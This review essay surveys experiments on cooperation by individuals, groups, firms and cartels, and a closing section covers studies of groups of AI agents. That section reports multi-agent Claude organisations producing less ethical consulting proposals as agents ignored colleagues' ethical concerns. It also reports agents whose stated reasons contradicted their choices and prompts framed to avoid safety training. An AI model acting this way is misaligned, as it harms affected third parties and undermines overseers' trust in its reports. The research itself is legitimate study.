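People may also cooperate less with outsiders because they have a good alternative within their own group. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2026), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, put online participants into global groups of six, each made up of two local groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, participants could each keep or invest one coin. If at least four of the six invested globally, all six received two coins each. In one version, participants could also invest locally, and if at least two members of a local group did so, all three received two coins each.

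Participants invested globally 68.1% of the time without the local option and 44.7% of the time with it. They were about as willing to contribute overall, keeping their coin 31.9% of the time without the local option and 28.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with the local option they divided their contributions between two aims, and the global group reached its target in 43.2% of rounds, compared with 71.4% without it. Average earnings were also slightly lower with the local option, at 32.4 coins compared with 34.6, even though it gave participants another way to earn money.

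Participants could have behaved this way without disliking the other local group. A local target needs only two people, so it may look easier to reach, and people may feel closer to a smaller group. Pilgrim and colleagues asked participants several times how strongly they identified with each group, and found that they identified more with a group when cooperation within it succeeded. Members of a group that cooperates well at first may therefore become more loyal to it, which could make them even more willing to invest in it.

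Higher rewards for wider cooperation offset much of this effect. When Pilgrim and colleagues raised the payment for reaching the global target from 2 to 2.5 coins, global investment rose from 44.7% to 60.7%, and local investment fell from 26.9% to 12.1%. Participants kept about the same share of coins for themselves.

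## Evidence on firms, managers and delegated decisions

In a company, different people often own the money, decide how to use it and carry out the decision. Laboratory groups rarely have this division. *The behaviour of corporate actors* (Engel, 2010) surveys research on organisations that do. Engel points out that outsiders often attribute an institution's behaviour to the institution itself rather than to the people inside it. Customers say, for example, that their bank raised its fees, not that a committee voted to raise them. This habit makes it meaningful to compare institutions with individuals who face the same task.

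In the working-paper version of the survey, Engel (2008) concluded that researchers understood managers and newly formed groups relatively well but knew little about how a more elaborate internal structure affects an organisation's dealings with outsiders. Internal structure includes who may decide, who reports to whom and who earns what from the result. Economists have run experiments on one part of it, delegation.

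### Delegation and blame

A manager who wants to cut jobs can order the cuts or leave the decision to someone else. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, give the example of consultancies that lend troubled companies a temporary executive. One consultancy advertised that the executive could take the unpopular decisions and then move on, leaving the permanent leadership "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

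Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested whether people use agents to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. In three experiments, participants either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, because the person who hires the agent feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders. Yet either of them could have given the recipient a fair share, unlike a voter, whose single vote is unlikely to decide the outcome.

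Bartling and Fischbacher measured who gets blamed when a decision is delegated. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose an equal split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unequal one, which gave A and player B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. In some versions, A could also delegate the choice to B, who could not refuse. A and B always earned the same from the split, so A did not need B's skills or a different point of view. In some versions, one receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away when both delegation and punishment were possible.

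| What happened | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unequal split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unequal split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and B chose the equal split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A chose the equal split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating shifted most of the punishment from A to B and was also A's most profitable choice. When A chose the split directly, A kept an average of 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points after punishment from the unequal split and about 4.8 from the equal one. B chose the unequal split 40% of the time, so A could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or 5.93 points, from delegating. When receivers could punish, 56% of A players delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not.

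Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people blame each player according to how much that player's choice raised the chance of the bad outcome, which may explain why receivers treated A so mildly. The unequal split occurred in 39% of all groups in this version and in 40% of those where A delegated, so A's decision to delegate hardly changed the chance. B then raised it from 40% to 100% by choosing the unequal split. A receiver who knew these rates and followed the rule strictly would have put almost all the blame on B. But about a quarter of the points that A and B lost came from A, probably because A could have guaranteed the equal split and did not. When A could delegate only to a die with the same 40% chance of choosing the unequal split, receivers took 2.98 points from A after a bad result, so delegating to chance gave A some protection, but less than delegating to a person.

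Delegation changed who took the blame more clearly than it changed the outcome. When receivers could punish, the unequal split occurred in 38% of groups without delegation and 39% with it. Without punishment, the figures were 65% and 80%, but each came from only about 35 groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In another version, participants played ten rounds in changing groups. The share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the unequal split occurred in 57% of cases. Delegation may do more harm once people have learned to use it, but the stakes were lower and there was no ten-round version without delegation, so experience alone could have made people more selfish.

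A delegate can also improve a selfish person's bargaining position. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an ultimatum experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which proposers earned more when they could pay a delegate to make unfair offers. Responders were more willing to accept unfair offers from a delegate, perhaps because rejecting them would have cost the delegate money too.

However, some people who want to be selfish make the decision themselves. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let people choose between dividing a sum themselves and leaving the division to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than agents did. A selfish person who delegates to a stranger takes a risk, because the stranger might be generous. An employer takes less risk, because it can choose its agents and dismiss those who give too much away. Firms may therefore get more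 selfish behaviour from delegation than people who delegate to strangers in a laboratory.

These experiments cover only a chain of two people. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) came closer to Engel's open question. They showed that a group's structure and communication influence how responsibility spreads among its members, and so affect decisions that harm outsiders. In a real hierarchy, this spread of responsibility would combine with the accountability that made laboratory leaders defect more, because a subordinate who decides for a superior can feel both less responsible to outsiders and more responsible to the superior.

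### Executives and bankers as participants

Firms might also behave selfishly because selfish people end up running them. If so, executives should be less trusting and less trustworthy than students, who supply most of the evidence on cooperation. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) compared 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills with 126 students at the University of Costa Rica.

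The experiment used the trust game. Each player started with ten units, and whatever the sender passed on was tripled, as usual. The sender also stated how much they wanted back. In a second version, the sender could threaten to fine the receiver four units for returning less than the requested amount. Under this threat, a selfish receiver would return at most four units.

| | Students | Executives |
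|---|---|---|
| Units sent, no fine available | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned, no fine available | 32% | 44% |
| Units sent, fine available | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Senders who threatened the fine | 79% | 61% |
| Share returned after a threat | 35% | 33% |
| Share returned when the sender chose not to threaten | 53% | 61% |

The executives sent more than the students and returned more for any given amount sent. Without the fine, a pair of executives earned 31.9 units in total and a pair of students earned 28.0, out of a possible range of 20 to 40. The executives therefore behaved less like the self-interested *homo economicus* than the students did.

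The comparison does not isolate the effect of being an executive. The executives were older, wealthier and more often men, and a unit was worth $2 to them but 20 cents to the students. They also played against other executives from the same industry, most of them at its annual conference, and may have trusted their colleagues more than the students trusted each other. Fehr and List set out to compare two very different groups, not to explain why they differ. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that firms defect because the people who run them are unusually selfish in private. It does not show how the same executives behave on behalf of their firms, since they played alone and for their own money.

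*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested whether bankers behave differently when they think of themselves as employees. The participants were 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. The researchers asked half about their work and the other half about unrelated matters. Everyone then tossed a coin several times in private and reported the results, knowing which side would earn them money. Nobody could identify an individual liar, but a group that reports far more than 50% winning tosses must contain some liars.

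The employees who had answered unrelated questions were honest on average, but the researchers estimated that 26% of those who had just thought about their job cheated. Employees in other industries did not become more dishonest when they thought about their work. Maréchal told Scientific American, in *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, that the key question was whether business culture makes bankers more dishonest or whether less honest people go into banking. The researchers assigned employees to the two groups at random, so career choice cannot explain the difference between them.

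Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, offered another interpretation, that the bankers behaved as their profession requires. He argued that the experiment cannot cleanly separate this from a bad business culture. The distinction matters less for comparing organisations with individuals, because on either reading the same person behaves differently in the role of employee. Böhm and colleagues similarly found that a mere group label made people defect more.

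However, the effect did not appear in a larger set of banks. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the same task with 1,282 people on three continents, including 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some dishonesty, but bankers who had thought about their work were not significantly more dishonest than those who had not. Bankers were also no more dishonest when they could win money for themselves than when it went to charity, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019).

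The new result does not show that the original one was wrong. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many institutions worried about unfavourable findings, so the researchers expect that only banks with a sound culture volunteered. The public in the countries they studied also did not expect bankers to be especially dishonest, unlike the public in the original study. Plausibly, only some banks bring out dishonesty in their staff, which would mean that no single answer fits all organisations. The coin task also measures honesty towards an experimenter and involves no partner who could cooperate or defect in return.

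### Firms in laboratory markets

Economists who run market experiments usually have one person play each firm. Raab and Schipper (2004), in *Cournot Competition between Teams*, call this the unitary player assumption. They note that some models of teams predict that a team will choose the same output as an individual, while theories of delegation give reasons to expect a difference.

Suppose, for example, that the price of a good is 120 minus the total output of two firms, and production costs nothing. If each firm produces either 30 or 40 units, their profits are as follows.

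| | B makes 30 | B makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes 30** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,500, 2,000 |
| **A makes 40** | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means restricting output. The Nash equilibrium remains at 40 units each even if the firms can choose any quantity.

Waichman and von Blanckenburg found no difference between individuals and teams in the standard version of such a market. They then ran a second experiment with 198 participants, who received what amounted to a recommendation to collude. In this experiment, individuals produced less and colluded more than teams, and the gap persisted in the second half. The discontinuity effect thus appeared once individuals had a reason to start by cooperating.

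Waichman and von Blanckenburg also found that neither discussion within teams nor seating teammates together caused the gap. This appears to conflict with Cooper and Kagel's experiment, in which joint discussion accounted for most of the difference. Both results may be right. Cooper and Kagel's teams worked out through discussion that cooperation was profitable, whereas a recommendation gives players that idea and leaves them to decide whether to follow it. Players who are responsible for someone else's earnings may be more reluctant to trust a rival to cooperate.

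Neither design gives the members of a firm conflicting interests, which real employees often have. Bornstein and Gneezy (2002), in *Price Competition Between Teams*, built such conflicts into a market with two teams of three. Each member named a price. The team with the lower total won the sale, and the other earned nothing. The prices members should ask for depend on how their team divides its income. When the team wins, a member who asked for one unit more gains a third of a unit if the team shares its income equally, but the full unit if each member receives their own price. When all three members ask for about the same price, a lost sale costs each of them the same under both rules, so members who keep their own price have three times the incentive to raise it. Two firms with the same total profits at stake could therefore compete more or less fiercely depending on how they pay their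 staff.

Owners can also deliberately use pay to make a manager compete more aggressively. In the market above, suppose that A's owner gives the manager a bonus for each unit sold and lowers the basic salary to compensate. The manager then produces more than would maximise profit at the rival's current output. If the bonus leads the manager to make 60 units and B knows this, B's best reply is to cut its output to 30. The price falls to 30, and A earns 1,800 instead of the 1,600 it would earn in equilibrium, while B earns only 900. But B's owner can also offer a bonus. When both owners choose the bonus that serves them best, each firm makes 48 units and earns 1,152. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over how to pay their managers, and their firms compete harder than they would if the owners ran them personally.

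The logic reverses when a less aggressive manager would make the rival less aggressive too, as often happens when firms compete on price. Owners should then reward their managers for cooperating. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested both predictions in the laboratory. Participants acting as owners chose competitive incentives for their agents where theory predicted them, but did not choose cooperative incentives where those would have been profitable. If real owners make the same mistake, delegation will make firms more competitive in some markets without making them more cooperative in others.

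### Cartels

Firms cooperate with each other outside the laboratory, sometimes for decades. In a cartel, competitors agree to raise prices or divide up the market. Each member could earn more for a while by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce an illegal agreement. Cartel members therefore face a repeated prisoner's dilemma and have to sustain cooperation without outside help.

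*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels convicted by United States or European Union authorities since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted seven years or more. They had two to 35 members, with an average of about seven, and most operated in industries dominated by a few large firms. An earlier review, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), found an average duration of about five years across a range of studies. Many cartels in those studies collapsed in less than a year, while many others lasted much longer.

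Convicted cartels are not a random sample. According to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates imply that authorities uncover only 10–33% of cartels. Cartels that fail within months may never attract attention, which would make the average duration too high, but some undetected cartels may last even longer than those in the sample. The dates also cover the whole time firms tried to collude, including periods when they failed. Members sometimes went on meeting when their agreement had little effect on prices, and in one case they later disagreed about whether the cartel had ended. The data therefore cannot provide a cooperation rate comparable to the roughly 50% for groups of students, but they do show that firms can sustain cooperation.

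This cooperation does not require kindness either. With the payoffs in the market table, a firm that expects grim trigger from its rival compares 1,800 for restricting output with 2,000(1 − δ) + 1,600δ for cheating, so it should restrict output if δ is above 0.5. Here δ is how much the firm values next year's profit relative to this year's. At an interest rate of 5% it is about 0.95, far above the threshold. Levenstein and Suslow found that changes in market interest rates had no effect on how long cartels lasted, but that members close to bankruptcy made a cartel less stable, as one would expect of firms with little future profit to protect.

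Cartels have more trouble with uncertainty than with impatience, because a firm whose sales drop may not know whether a rival has cheated. Of the 81 cartels studied, about a third had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though some may have retaliated because they were already failing. Many cartels tolerated occasional cheating for years, and only six ended mainly because of it.

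These arrangements resemble what laboratory players do when they can. Groups in Cason and Mui's experiment with random errors favoured forgiving strategies, and players in Kagel's experiment usually repaired a broken agreement by compensating the injured side. Cartel members can also talk at length, exchange sales figures and pay a trade association or an auditor to check the figures. An organisation with accountants and records of past dealings may be better equipped to cooperate than the groups of three students that represent organisations in most experiments.

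Firms can cooperate with one another at the expense of outsiders. In the example, collusion raises the price from 40 to 60 and the two firms' combined profit by 400, but buyers lose 1,400 in consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. A player who gave everyone's gains and losses equal weight would refuse to join. Cartel members can also be aggressive towards competitors who do not belong. One competitor complained to the European Commission that a cartel of pipe makers had lured away its key managers and interfered with its contracts to drive it out of business.

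### Should firms resemble *homo economicus*?

Companies might behave more selfishly than individuals, whatever their staff are like, because managers have duties to the owners, their pay may depend on profits, and competition may eliminate firms that earn too little. In *Corporate Honesty and Business Education*, Gintis and Khurana (2006) trace how these ideas became dominant in American business schools from the 1970s on, and reject the view of managers that came with them.

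The argument from owners' interests is that a generous manager gives away other people's money. Someone who would happily give up $100 of their own to help a stranger may feel obliged not to give up $100 of a pension fund's. The main objection is that a duty to owners is a duty to serve their aims, which may include more than making money. In a laboratory experiment by Szymczak (2026), people who hired agents set them ethically constrained targets and paid wages close to standards of fairness. The agents were free to affect a third party's earnings, and on average they moved money away from that party. Agents with more prosocial traits gave no more than others. But unenforceable contract terms still influenced what the agents did, so owners who want restraint may get some by asking for it.

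Legal duties also apply to only part of an organisation. Gindis and Micheler (2024) argue in *Institutional theory for corporate law* that company-law scholars who concentrate on boards and their duties to shareholders have lost touch with the organisation that the law is supposed to support. Most dealings between firms take place well below board level, among buyers, engineers and sales staff who may have known their counterparts for years.

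Incentive pay, such as shares and options, is meant to align managers' interests with owners', so that even a purely selfish manager will maximise the value of the company. Gintis and Khurana object that managers can manipulate the information that moves share prices in the short term, so pay linked to the share price may reward them for deceiving the owners. The firm then fails to pursue its own long-term profit, so it does not resemble *homo economicus* even though its manager does. Such a manager might also break a profitable long-term relationship with another firm to improve this year's figures.

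Incentives can also weaken cooperation inside the firm. In Fehr and List's trust game, executives who threatened a fine earned 10.0 units on average, while those who could have threatened one but did not earned 16.5. Executives who made no threat also sent more money, which explains part of the difference, but receivers returned less after a threat even after controlling for the amount sent. The size of this effect varies between experiments. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated a well-known experiment on the subject three times, with 364 participants, and found that the harm from control was mostly small. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, people worked much less hard when an incentive was described as a pay cut for shirking than when it was described as an equivalent bonus.

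The argument from survival does not depend on anyone's motives. Firms that pass up profits will run short of money or be taken over, so after a while only profitable ones should remain, as if all managers had been selfish from the start. But this process favours defection only where defection is more profitable. Where two firms meet repeatedly, those that cooperate can earn more than those that don't, as cartels and the more experienced Ohio teams did. Gintis and Khurana add that where nobody can write a complete contract, honest partners may achieve better results than partners who rely on financial incentives alone. Selection need not even favour firms that try to maximise profit. In the market with sales bonuses, a firm whose manager cared too much about sales earned twice as much as a rival whose manager cared only about profit. Selection was also probably weak in many of the industries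 where cartels formed, because they had so few competitors.

All three arguments therefore suggest that firms will seldom give up money with no prospect of a return, as an individual does by cooperating in a single anonymous round, but not that firms are selfish in general. They imply much less about long relationships, where cooperation can be profitable.

### Organisation or incentives

A researcher measuring the effect of being an organisation would need to observe an organisation and an individual with the same choices and payoffs. Such pairs are rare in markets. A company differs from a private person in its wealth, legal risks, access to advice and expected lifespan, and each of these differences can affect which choice is best for it. Outsiders also usually don't know the payoffs, so when a firm refuses to share a patent, they can't easily tell whether it has defected in a prisoner's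 dilemma or declined an offer that was bad for both sides.

Field data are better at showing the effect of incentives, because incentives sometimes change while the organisation stays the same. Cartels became significantly more likely to break up after 1995, when authorities stepped up their efforts against international price-fixing. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to several cartels at once. While under investigation for one in vitamins, it confessed to another in methionine, an animal-feed additive, in return for leniency, but did not mention a third in methylglucamine. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the difference to profits: a large producer had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

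Even these changes seldom happen separately. Gintis and Khurana describe how Hong Kong's government set up an anti-corruption commission in 1974 and combined new penalties with a campaign in schools. The share of people who considered under-the-table payments legitimate in business fell from 38% in 1977 to 7% by 1986. They credit the combination for this drop, but the figures cannot show how much each part contributed, or whether companies changed because their employees held different values or because bribery had become riskier.

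Comparing owner-run firms with firms run by hired managers would hold the market constant, but they also differ in size, age and access to credit. An experiment could make a closer comparison by having executives like those in Costa Rica play the same game once for their own money and once for their company's, and by varying whether they must report the result to a superior.

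## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Firms and private individuals rarely face the same choice with the same payoffs, but a single AI agent and a group of agents easily could. An AI agent is typically a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that acts on instructions. A researcher could have one copy of a model play a prisoner's dilemma alone, have three copies play it as a team, and repeat both versions hundreds of times.

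Searches of recent preprints found no study comparing a single language model with a group of models that discuss a social dilemma and make one joint choice, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Many papers compare "single-agent" with "multi-agent" systems, but the terms often mean something else. For instance, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) reviews an ultimatum game experiment in which the "single agent" was one model playing both sides and the "multi-agent" system was two models playing one side each.

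In the experiments where groups of people defected more than individuals, each group made a joint choice. Some studies of AI agents have models deliberate, but not about a social dilemma. Others give agents group labels or vary the number of agents, but each agent still chooses for itself, so these studies don't match the experiments with people.

### Models that deliberate together

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with groups of two or three copies of the same model. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, were given moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Single models rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement, but each agent still gave its own rating.

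Groups rated directly harming someone for the greater good as more acceptable than single models did. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times those of single models, and pairs and trios did not differ significantly. Discussion did not significantly change the ratings when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

The agents had no opponent and nothing to gain, so we can't tell how these groups would play a prisoner's dilemma. Some models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, which should favour cooperation, since cooperating raises the two sides' combined earnings. Others became more willing to break moral rules, which could make them more likely to exploit an opponent.

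Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built organisations of AI agents that have different roles and delegate work to each other, which makes them more like a firm than a group of students. In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did 12 tasks, either as a single agent or as an organisation. Ten tasks were consulting jobs based on conduct that US regulators had acted against, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

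The organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, the researchers measured ethics mainly by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal gave those from single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and those from organisations 0.38. Single agents refused more jobs, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

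Transcripts suggest several reasons for the gap. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole project. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Shen and colleagues liken this to the diffusion of responsibility among people.

The gap depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting jobs and nearly disappeared in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or no gap in most scenarios. None of these organisations had another player to cooperate with, so the results are closer to those of the experiments in which people gave less to a recipient when they delegated the decision.

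Deliberation might also change how well models understand a game. In groups of people, one member who sees the best strategy often convinces the rest. But *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that agents with a shared goal sometimes exchanged too little information and reasoned poorly, though discussion also gave them chances to correct errors. Better reasoning would not necessarily make agents more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models designed to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games, where each agent decides alone.

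### Populations of models and people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models in place of the participants. In each round, every agent made one choice that applied to all its neighbours in a network. One network was a regular lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with between two and 16 neighbours each.

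The study compares models with people, not groups with individuals, and each of its many agents chose alone. The payoffs also differ from those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a lone defector earned 10, and everyone else earned nothing, so a player could not protect itself against a defector by defecting.

The researchers first tried nine models that anyone can download, which cooperated at very different rates. They used a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human average, so some of the agreement in the table below comes from that choice. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

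| Network | People's cooperation | Llama 4's cooperation | Spread among people | Spread among Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Varied number of neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Varied number, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off among both people and AI agents, but the individual agents did not follow human decision rules. People's cooperation changed roughly in proportion to how many neighbours had just cooperated, and the pattern depended on whether they had cooperated or defected themselves. The agents often reacted more sharply to the number of cooperating neighbours, and in the fixed lattice, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people. Replacing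 a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made some results more human-like, but the agents' decision rules still did not match people's.

Teams of AI models could defect more than single models by the same margin as human groups defect more than individuals, but for different reasons. Discussion changes a human group's choice when its members disagree at first, and copies of one model may disagree too rarely for discussion to have this effect.

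Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, also found that models only partly resembled people when they tested six models individually in an experiment previously run with humans. The people had cooperated 9% of the time when no further round could follow and 38% when there was a 75% chance of another. The models also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they applied rules like this more rigidly than people did and adapted less to changes in the game.

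### Group labels

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied arbitrary group labels like those that made people defect more in Böhm and colleagues' experiments. Eight agents belonged to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and then made a series of separate decisions of the same kind. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests with three Claude models. Every agent decided alone, and the game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

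Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the in-group member minus the points given to the out-group member. In earlier studies of this kind, agents had to give all the points away, so being generous did not reduce their own points. Chen ran this version and another in which agents could keep points. The first two columns of numbers show how much a label alone raised favouritism in each version. For the last three columns, Chen let agents keep points, hid the labels and replaced the ten rounds with an invented record of how everyone had behaved.

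| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Each group favoured itself | Own group favoured the other | Insider was stingy, outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
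| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Stakes greatly reduced the effect of group labels on the models that responded to them. What agents had seen their group do mattered more. Nearly all the models favoured their own group if the record showed each group favouring itself, and favoured the other group if the record showed their own group doing so. When everyone in the record had split the points evenly, favouritism was at most 1.6 points. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which normally split points evenly, followed a record of favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own.

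How an individual had treated the agent could outweigh how the groups had behaved. In the last column, each group had favoured its own members, but the insider had treated the agent badly and the outsider had treated it well. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the insider. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen groups do and have no fixed loyalty to their own group.

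In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas while their groups competed. Repetition and competition together reliably sustained cooperation within groups, but neither did so alone. As in the tournament between pairs of people, competition between groups affected how members treated their partners, but each member still chose separately.

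### The number of agents

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents in a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both score points if the words match. Agents remember only their last five encounters. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B with word pairs such as "her" and "his". To simulate large populations, they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

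Interaction within a population could strengthen single agents' preference for a word, create a preference where they had none, or reverse it. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small populations, chance early on could decide the outcome. Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, those that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

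"Misalignment" in the title refers to a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the population settles on, not a departure from human values. Agents in the naming game cannot gain by exploiting a partner, because both always receive the same score. The game therefore resembles the coordination games in which groups of people were no more competitive than individuals.

Quadir's article for City St George's, University of London, quotes Flint as seeing no reason why cooperation should be immune to such size effects. That is plausible, since people cooperate less when more of them play a dilemma, each deciding separately, but the naming game does not test it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's influence on agents' opinions stayed about the same or grew slightly as populations increased from 20 to 500, but that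 experiment did not involve joint choices either.

### Prompts, training data and motives

Psychologists separated fear from greed by giving people a safe way to withdraw and asking them about their reasons. Similar tests on language models would be harder to interpret, because people in experiments can keep the money they earn, whereas a model's payoffs are numbers in a prompt. The prompt may also include a goal. If an agent is instructed to maximise its own score and defects, it may only be following instructions.

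Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, showed that such instructions have a large effect. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write cooperative, neutral or aggressive strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies almost always cooperated with each other, while its aggressive ones did so only 30% of the time. When the game was presented as a story about academics who could hide findings from a colleague, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

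Prompts can also produce cooperation that no obvious motive explains. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had six copies of a model play a game in which each player starts with 40 units and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, all players lose their remaining money with probability *p*. If each player pays 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so paying benefits the group only when *p* is above one half.

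Of the five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite), four paid even when there was no risk of loss (*p* = 0) and paying could not help anyone. These payments therefore cannot reflect fear of losing the money or concern for the group. The models still paid when moral language was removed from the prompt, but most paid less when the prompt said that only their own final payoff mattered. Several models correctly identified which plan would earn more at different levels of risk, yet hardly changed their contributions.

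An agent's account of its reasons may be no more reliable. In one of Chen's experiments, another group mistreated the agents' group, and the agents could join a neutral third group. None of the GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up three of their ten points.

Some prompts ask the model to predict a player's choice instead of making its own. In a preprint of the naming-game paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked what "Player 1" would do so that the model's safety training would be less likely to interfere. The answers may therefore reflect what the model expects of a typical player.

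A further problem is that the models' training text probably includes many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and of how people play it. A model told that it represents a group might defect because it has learned that groups do. Willis and colleagues disguised the game as stories, such as a negotiation over trade, but both models still seemed to recognise it and used strategies from game theory. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make recognition less likely, though models could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

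Chen replies to this objection by pointing to the agents that favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. A model reciting the textbook result on minimal groups would have favoured its own group. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply reciting that result, but conformity is also a familiar finding in psychology, and they may have learned that pattern from text as well. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero, but the effect persisted under every wording on nine stronger models.
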